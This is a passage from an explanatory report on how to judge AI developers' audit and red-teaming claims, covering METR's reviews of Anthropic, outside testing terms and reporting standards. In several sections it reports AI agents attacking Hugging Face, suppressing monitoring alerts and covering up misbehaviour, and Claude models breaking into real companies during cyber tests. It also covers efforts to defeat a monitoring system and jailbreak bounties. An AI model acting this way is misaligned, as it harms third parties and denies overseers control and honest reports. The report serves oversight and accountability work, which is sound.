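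| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's inner workings, decision records, samples of logs, and staff, over months | Moderate; the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving her | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | Problems in areas she did not sample, long-running concealment, secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Any system, process or decision, including model weights and training data, over several years | Low; the auditor assumes that the monitoring works | The whole company | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
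| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, plus short-notice inspections and tests of the computer chips, continuously and by several separate teams | Almost none | The whole company, including its hardware | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of, unknown flaws in cryptography |

At AAL-1, an auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between a company's policy and its other documents. At AAL-2, she can repeat some of the company's own tests and check whether staff followed the release procedure for a particular model. She is then testing operating effectiveness, as the investor did at Corran Cells by comparing release forms with the oven log. Someone who wants to know whether a developer follows its safety policy therefore needs at least an AAL-2 audit.

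An audit's scope matters as much as the auditor's access, because an auditor can be right about the system she examined and still give a misleading picture of the company. The developer may have sold a customer a version with looser safeguards, or protected its public service well but left the model's weights on a poorly guarded server. It may also relax a filter after the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an audit misleading within days or weeks, and they want certificates to lapse automatically when something important changes. A reader should therefore check which version the auditor examined and when.

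A January 2026 paper called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for the most capable AI systems. It set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, and the paper said they might not be ready until 2027, even with prompt investment.

Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, about $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. A small start-up might struggle to pay for even the lowest level. These sums are trivial for the largest developers, so cost is not a convincing reason for them to stop at AAL-1.

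The levels are also only a proposal, so if a company described its audit as AAL-2, a reader would have to compare the auditor's access with the definition. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation.

### Objections to confidential audits

In the Gujarat trial, auditors reported pollution far more honestly once the plants no longer chose and paid them. AI evaluators are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Brundage and colleagues discuss other funding sources, including insurers, an industry levy, and a regulator-run fund, but recommend none because there is little evidence on which works best. They would require someone other than the developer to pay for an AAL-3 audit.

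Changing who pays evaluators would not be enough, because they also need the developer's permission to see its next model. An evaluator who takes no money from a developer may still soften her criticism to keep that access. Removing this pressure would require giving evaluators a right to access models without the developer's permission.

Auditors also lack agreed standards to audit against. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria that were detailed enough, and companies negotiate the terms of most evaluations privately. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a first standard, AEF-1. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on the result. But it governs the evaluators' conduct, and a developer's own promises may still be too vague to audit.

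The objection that matters most to the public is that a redacted summary only shifts readers' trust from the company to the auditor. That is an improvement if the auditor has less to gain than the company from a favorable result and more to lose from a false one, but readers often can't tell whether this is the case. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor should certify any public summary as fair, and that the company's board and in some cases regulators should get the full report. Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the main steps and reach similar conclusions. These measures would help, but most readers would still be relying on people they can't check.

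Developers can fairly object that every auditor who holds their secrets is another target for thieves. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Several people who wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that evaluate AI companies and would get more work if the audits it proposes became normal. Three are from METR, and the paper counts a METR review among the first AAL-1 audits. This is a reason to read the reviews themselves before accepting the AAL-1 grade, though it doesn't make the paper's arguments wrong.

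### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

For the review in METR (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report and supplied further evidence in writing and in conversation. METR did two more reviews of this kind in early 2026, and they are a good guide to what an outsider can find with this much access.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is about the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 will act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. A small team began the review on 11 February and submitted it to Anthropic for clearance on 4 March. The team read the full text of Anthropic's report and asked for clarification on more than two dozen points.

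Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version. METR read all five and judged that publishing them would have done the company some harm without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It added that part of one passage could probably be published with little harm, and that one passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive. No outsider could have made these judgments from the public version, and they are among the most useful things a confidential reviewer can report.

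Some of METR's other judgements are harder for a reader to assess. METR had asked for more analysis of why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research. It dropped the objection after Anthropic explained the cause in private, but the explanation was not made public. METR did, however, publish some unflattering facts. Anthropic had told it that one set of experiments, on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems, and that an automated check for bad incentives in training had failed to run on 4% of the training environments.

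#### A survey of 16 employees

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows what can go wrong when a reviewer relies on the company's word. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could.

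Five of them had first given other answers. Three had said it was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. In its March review of the sabotage report, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers to no. While working on the later review, METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

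METR had therefore repeated a false statement in March and corrected it only when the company supplied more detail. The mistake was small, but limited assurance allows mistakes of this kind. Even in the later review, METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

The survey was weak evidence. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have counted as a "no". METR also thought that the survey's wording might have encouraged staff to play down the model's abilities.

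METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to support that conclusion. It relied instead on its own tests of the model, and on people having used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. If the review had stayed private, Anthropic could have truthfully announced that METR had examined its report and agreed with it, and most readers would have taken this as praise for the company's reasoning.

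METR (2026) published two versions of this review, one assessing Anthropic's report as received and one allowing for the corrections METR expected. It recommended reading the original. This is good practice, because a reader who sees only the later version can't tell which faults the company fixed after the reviewer pointed them out.

#### The power to block a review

Anthropic could have vetoed either of the 2026 reviews. It also checked both for sensitive information, and the only resulting change was that METR reworded one minor point in the sabotage review. The published criticism is good evidence that Anthropic did not use its veto to silence METR on the points it criticized. METR was also free throughout to say that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared.

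In the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a company could withdraw without the public knowing at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. It could also remove or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says the terms were better than earlier ones that required company approval of certain evaluation reports, but that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

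If companies can quietly withdraw from a review, the public can be misled even when every published report is accurate. Suppose an evaluator reviews 20 companies and finds serious problems at five. If three of those five withdraw, the public sees 17 reports, of which two, or 12%, describe serious problems, while the true share is 25%. METR wants to limit companies to redactions in future, which would remove this bias if it also ended the right to withdraw.

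#### What METR did not review

METR did not examine the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, which includes the time when METR was reviewing a different section of the report.

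METR could hardly have found a fault in an area it had not agreed to cover, just as the social auditors at Rana Plaza could not have certified the building's structure. But anyone who took "reviewed by METR" to cover the whole February report would have been misled about a serious failure. METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report, on misalignment and on automated research, but not the section on chemical and biological weapons.

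### The outside reports on the Hugging Face attack

In August 2026, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research each published a report on the attack OpenAI's models had carried out on Hugging Face the month before. OpenAI published its own account the same day. METR called its work a "brief independent investigation" and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how a test was scoring them, rather than to steal the answers.

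That conclusion depends on the agents' messages and recorded reasoning, which were presumably on OpenAI's systems. If the investigators could search all of these records, the finding deserves a lot of weight. If OpenAI chose which ones to hand over, it deserves much less, for the same reason that Corran Cells should not pick its own test sheets. A reader should check each report for the dates of the work, the limits on access, and any right OpenAI had to remove passages or stop publication. In July, METR had published a list of the questions that an outside investigation of such incidents should answer, the access it might need, and how it should share its findings. That list is a fair standard for METR's own report.

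Complete access would not help if the records were incomplete. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most critical security systems. Some of OpenAI's agents had been able to suppress alerts, so an investigator needs a second source, such as the victim's server logs, to check the developer's records for gaps.

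An investigation of one attack also isn't an audit of the company's safety practices. It may explain what these agents did without establishing how often staff ignored the safety framework in other tests. Later in October, METR reported on a direct check of one safeguard, OpenAI's internal monitoring system. One METR employee and one Redwood employee had spent three weeks trying to defeat it and had found several new weaknesses. A reader can conclude that the system existed and had faults, but not that it works now, since OpenAI may not have fixed them.

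### New duties and pledges

The law has required few developers to accept an outside audit. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must already get independent evaluations of their models, unless they can't find qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide do this work full-time, so a company might really be unable to find one, or might be using the shortage as an excuse. A regulator should ask which evaluators the company approached.

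In California, the 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers some protection in court if a private body certified them. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers broad legal protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off, because developers would have less reason to be careful and the public would have gained no real check on them.

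A legally required audit is also only as useful as the standard the auditor applies. If a law requires an audit against a safety framework that the developer wrote itself, companies with vaguer promises will find it easier to pass.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment but no penalty.

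Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match this. An evaluator who is there every day could see decisions as staff make them, which is close to what AAL-3 requires. But an evaluator who needs the company's approval to publish, or whom the company can remove after a critical report, would have AAL-3 access with much less independence. Until the companies publish the terms, these pledges are evidence only of what they intend to do.

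### Questions for any audit claim

A company can answer all the questions below without revealing secrets. The right-hand column applies them to METR's review of the section on automated research.

| Question | METR's review |
|---|---|
| Who did the audit, and have they confirmed the company's description of it? | METR, which published its own findings |
| Who paid, and what else does the auditor need from the company? | METR's account of the review process doesn't mention payment; METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to see non-public material |
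| What did the audit cover, and what did it leave out? | One section, on Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models; it did not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview |
| What did the auditor see that the public can't? | An internal review of the report, some results of monitoring for faster AI research, and the survey questions |
| What did the auditor take on trust? | Anthropic's summaries of its conversations with the five employees |
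| Did the auditor test what staff do, or assess documents? | It assessed Anthropic's argument, and did not test whether staff follow the safety policy |
| When did the work take place? | From 6 March to 27 April 2026 |
| Who could change or block the report? | Anthropic could redact it or veto it, and did neither |
| What did the auditor conclude, and from what evidence? | That the risk was very low, based largely on evidence from outside Anthropic's report |
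| What would make the conclusion out of date? | A more capable model, among other things |

If a company refuses to say who could block the report, a reader should assume that the company itself could. Most developers have negotiated their own terms with evaluators, and one that had given up its veto would have good reason to say so.

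## Judging claims of red-teaming when the standard is not public

An AI developer that says "the model was red-teamed before release" tells readers only that somebody tried to make the model misbehave. Readers don't know what kind of misbehaviour the testers looked for, how hard they tried, or what the developer did about the results.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six red-teaming exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and found no agreement on what the term covers. The testers included handpicked specialists, crowdworkers, visitors to a live event and other language models. The organisers of only half the exercises published examples of the harmful behaviour they found. The American government's definition at the time, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", would cover a test lasting an afternoon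 or a year. Feffer and colleagues considered red-teaming useful, but thought that presenting it as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater".

Outsiders can now learn somewhat more about how developers test their models. In 2026, four developers named their outside testers in response to a questionnaire, and researchers have proposed several standards for reporting tests. Under California's SB 53, a developer's report on a new frontier model must also summarise how far outside evaluators took part. But a developer could write that summary in one line, and none of these changes settles what counts as red-teaming.

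### Two tests behind one sentence

Suppose Pellam, a fictional AI developer, announces that "outside experts extensively red-teamed our chatbot before release". Either of these tests would make the claim true, on a generous reading of "extensively".

| | Two-day test | Six-week test |
|---|---|---|
| Harms sought | Insults and remarks that would embarrass Pellam | Help with making a chemical weapon |
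| Testers | Ten public-relations consultants | Eight chemists and four specialists in getting round safety filters |
| Time | 120 hours in total | About 2,000 hours in total |
| Model version | A prototype from two months before release | A near-final version, then the released one |
| Safeguards | On | On for half the time, off for the other half |
| Pass mark | None | Fixed in advance: with safeguards on, no usable answer to any of 20 questions |
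| Result | 31 offensive answers | Usable answers to 3 questions with safeguards on and 14 with them off |
| Repair | Pellam blocked the 31 prompts and did not retest | Pellam retrained the filter, and a new team failed to get past it in two weeks |

The consultants learned nothing about chemical weapons because they never asked about them. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that the type of risk named in the testers' instructions affects what they find roughly as much as the choice of model does. A low count of harms therefore partly reflects the instructions, and a test can't show that a harm is absent if nobody told the testers to look for it.

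Time matters because some weaknesses rarely show. If one chemistry prompt in 500 gets a dangerous answer, the consultants would have an 18% chance of finding the weakness with 100 such prompts, according to the sampling formula used for the battery records. With 5,000 prompts, the chance is over 99.9%. The formula treats each attempt as an independent draw, but a skilled tester learns from each refusal and a bored one repeats nearly the same prompt, so the number of hours means little unless the testers' skill is also known. Feffer and colleagues found that testers with little time sometimes kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

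In late 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how models behave under attack. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. A safeguard that withstands two days of attacks may therefore fail over six weeks.

Testing a model with safeguards on measures the product that customers get, while testing it with safeguards off measures what the model could do for someone who got past them or stole it. In the six-week test, the model gave 3 answers with the filter on and 14 with it off. The filter blocked most of these answers, so Pellam needs to guard the unfiltered version closely. If Pellam published only the result with the filter on, the model itself would look much safer than it is.

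A company has to set the pass mark before the test, because if it sees the results first, it can call almost anything a pass. Fixes need retesting because a block on 31 exact prompts may fail as soon as someone rewords one. A retest by the original team is better than none, but new testers are more likely to try something the engineers did not anticipate.

### What developers said about their outside testers

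The AI Safety Index questionnaire asked developers about pre-release tests by outside organisations. The answers are unverified but more specific than most public statements. The table combines these answers with what the Future of Life Institute found in the system cards.

| | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
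| Testers named | The US and UK governments' AI testing institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Eight firms, including Scale AI, Apollo Research and Irregular | The UK institute |
| Deepest access | A version with no safety training or filters | Filters off in each tester's own field | A version with no safety training or filters | Pre-release versions, with the model's full written reasoning for some tests |
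| Longest continuous access | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not specified | Not specified |
| Payment | Offered to all; some decline | Paid | Not specified | Not specified |
| Publication of pre-release results | Needs OpenAI's approval | Google DeepMind's own summary | Not specified | By testers after Anthropic's review and possible redaction, or in Anthropic's summary |

Z.ai said it had commissioned no such tests. The institute found no public mention of any by DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, and xAI's system card did not specify any.

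Naming outside testers is useful because readers can look up each tester's expertise. Google DeepMind often left its outside assessors unnamed in 2025 but has since named three. It also said they covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. It did not say who tested what, so readers can't tell whether the people who tested for weapons risks had any expertise in biology.

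OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say that payment never depends on the result. Testers may still be lenient with a client in the hope of repeat work, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat were. OpenAI listed only three organisations with which it had no financial ties: the two government institutes and METR. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, because it had limited capacity and was already working on a longer project with OpenAI. By OpenAI's account, then, the two government institutes were the only testers of GPT-5.5 with no financial ties to the company.

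Publication terms limit what readers learn about outside testing. OpenAI lets testers publish freely about a released model if they do the work independently after release. Pre-release results fall under a confidentiality agreement, and testers need OpenAI's approval to publish them. OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system cards, though it first shows testers its summaries so they can check the facts. Google DeepMind also has the final say over its equivalent reports, called model cards. Any description of outside testing in these documents is therefore the company's account, even if accurate.

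OpenAI says that government institutes that test models sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private. A missing report is therefore weak evidence that a company suppressed bad news. To find out who wanted it withheld, an outsider should ask both the tester and the company.

A company can also say it tested a model "before release" when the tests finished after its own employees had started using it. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished after many teams inside the company were already using the model, whereas Meta said its tests finished before broad internal use. OpenAI's tests could still inform its decision on public release, but not its earlier decision to let those teams use the model.

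Developers also pay outsiders to attack their models. From April to June 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first "universal jailbreak" of GPT-5.5, a single method that would get past the model's biological safeguards on all five questions in a set. OpenAI made this criterion public but required participants to keep their prompts, the model's answers and everything they discovered confidential. An outsider who knows the criterion can at least ask OpenAI whether anyone met it.

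Knowing who ran a test isn't enough to judge how independent it was. Gray Swan attacked a model for OpenAI before release, under OpenAI's terms, but it says it pays for the tests in its own tracker and controls the findings. The tracker ranks an OpenAI model best at not cheating on tasks. This isn't evidence of favouritism, but readers should know that OpenAI has also been a client.

### Standards for reporting a test

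*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks on chemical and biological risks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring method. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and nothing otherwise. Under the criteria, a report should state the exact version tested, the safeguards active at the time and the number of questions, and give an example question with its answer. Developers should also say what would prove their conclusion wrong, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed about what the results meant.

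For full marks, a report must state what score would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the developer chose that score before or after the test. In one of the standard's examples, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level skill in solving laboratory problems, because novices reach 60%. A higher score would lead to more tests.

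Readers can use numbers like these to check a developer's claim. Suppose a model correctly answers 27 of 48 test questions, or 56%. That is below the 60% mark, but if the questions are a sample of those the developer could have asked, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. The model's true level could be between about 42% and 70%, so the developer shouldn't claim to have ruled the ability out. Without the number of questions, a reader couldn't calculate this margin and would see only that the model passed.

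The number of runs matters too. Gray Swan's tracker gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a cheating rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios. If the model had faced each scenario once and either cheated or not, the lowest possible rate above zero would be 4%, so the figure must average repeated runs or use a finer score. A reader needs to know which before drawing conclusions from the gap between 0.8% and the 4.1% it gives for two Anthropic models.

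STREAM's creators acknowledge two limits. STREAM grades the report, not the test, so a developer could earn full marks for honestly describing a bad test. It is also not sufficient for red-teaming, where people improvise. A red-teaming report would also need to answer questions from the list by Feffer and colleagues, such as what instructions the testers received, what expertise they had, how much time they were given, and who is responsible for repairs.

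*Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks developers whether they tested earlier versions and left the results out. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck. If Pellam tests five similar versions, there is a 67% chance that at least one passes. If it then reports only that result, readers will see what looks like a single successful test. The proposal also asks what legal or strategic limits affected publication, and suggests publishing hashes of test plans that must stay private.

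*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) covers models that companies use themselves. It proposes that developers put the full method of every evaluation, including the prompts and scoring rules, in a technical annex so that other developers can repeat the test and auditors can check it. Developers would report on insider threats to regulators in a separate confidential annex. The paper also calls for more, including red-teaming, after a large jump in a model's abilities, and allows a shorter routine report when little has changed.

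If developers followed these standards, outsiders could check several things without any inside access.

| What the report states | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| The exact version tested | Whether customers are using the same version |
| Which safeguards were on | Whether the result describes the product or the model underneath |
| The pass mark, with a hash published before the test | Whether the company changed the mark, once it reveals the text |
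| The number of questions and runs | Whether the result is clear of the pass mark or within the margin of error |
| All earlier tests of the model | Whether a named tester remembers one that is missing |

Outsiders can already do some of this work. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. The reports predate the standard, so information missing from them doesn't show that a developer broke a promise.

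### Tests that did not run as described

All these standards depend on the developer knowing how its test ran. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had been wrong about how some of its own tests ran. In these tests, models try to break into a simulated computer network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular, they did. In three incidents, a model reached the internet and broke into a real organisation's systems.

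Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incidents to April. Neither company noticed until Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic found all three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been in its own files for up to three months, but it reviewed them only because of a competitor's accident. The victims could not have warned the public either. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that two of the organisations did not know about the break-ins until Anthropic contacted them, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

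The Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, after the first of these runs. Its questions about testers, access and payment could not have revealed the problem, because nobody involved knew of it. If Anthropic had written that its partner tested the models in a sealed environment, that would have been an honest mistake.

Reading a sample of the records would probably have missed it too. Only six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed led to break-ins, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including one. Checking before the first run whether the test machines could reach the internet would have been far more effective. Anthropic lists this check, along with live monitoring, among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. An outsider should ask who confirmed that the test set-up matched its description, and when.

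OpenAI and Meta also named Irregular as a tester. That is not evidence that their tests had the same fault, but it lets a journalist ask both companies whether they looked for it, which she could not have done if they had written only "external partners".

Anthropic deserves some credit for searching its records and publishing what it found. It later agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic also mentioned another incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute had reported from its own testing of the model Claude Mythos 5.

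### What can stay secret

Developers have good reasons to withhold parts of a test, and the best is to prevent misuse. A question about a dangerous pathogen, printed with a model's correct answer, gives readers a set of instructions. A full account of how testers got past a filter would help attackers at least until the developer fixed the filter, and other companies' models might have the same weakness. After its incidents, Anthropic withheld most of the records to protect the organisations that its models had broken into.

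The other strong reason is contamination. If test questions appear online, a later model may learn the answers during training, and its score will then measure memory instead of ability. Meta said in its safety report that, for one test of AI research skill, it had removed the problems from the training data and blocked internet access. A developer can also cause contamination by keeping the testers' questions and training on them. The EU Code of Practice bars signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the testers' permission. Google DeepMind says it doesn't log them, and OpenAI says testers can ask it not to keep them, where technically feasible.

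Neither reason applies to the facts in Pellam's table. The number of chemists, the hours they worked and the version they tested would not help anyone make a weapon, and a model that read them in training would score no better. Even the test material can be partly public. McCaslin and colleagues show an example question with the pathogen and the laboratory steps blacked out, which still lets an expert judge how hard the test was. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, they suggest that the developer show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* suggests describing the main features of the testers' instructions when the exact wording has to stay private.

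Competition is a weaker reason for secrecy because it can cover almost anything a company would like to hide. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be true of research methods, but readers largely have to trust METR's conclusions, and METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

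METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much was withheld. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had reported no redactions, although Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. But they had worked only from Anthropic's written report, so there was less to redact. They reviewed an argument, so a company that called their work "external testing" would mislead readers.

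*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also suggests that evaluators state whether redactions affect their conclusions. It warns that a developer that controls publication can reduce the disclosure to a statement that a review took place. "The model was red-teamed" is such a statement.

If Pellam had run the six-week test, it could publish this instead:

> Eight chemists and four specialists in evading safety filters, from [organisation], spent about 2,000 hours between [date] and [date] trying to get [version] to help with chemical weapons. Safeguards were on for half of that time. On [date], we registered the pass mark, which was no usable answer to any of 20 questions with safeguards on. The testers got usable answers to three questions with safeguards on and 14 with them off. We retrained the filter. A second team then spent two weeks on [released version] with safeguards on and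 got no usable answers. [Government institute] has read the questions and confirms that they are a serious test. We [could / could not] remove passages from the testers' report.

The sentence about the three usable answers is the best evidence in Pellam's statement that the testers were competent, though Pellam's press office would probably want to cut it. A team that finds nothing may have faced a safe model or may not have known how to attack it.
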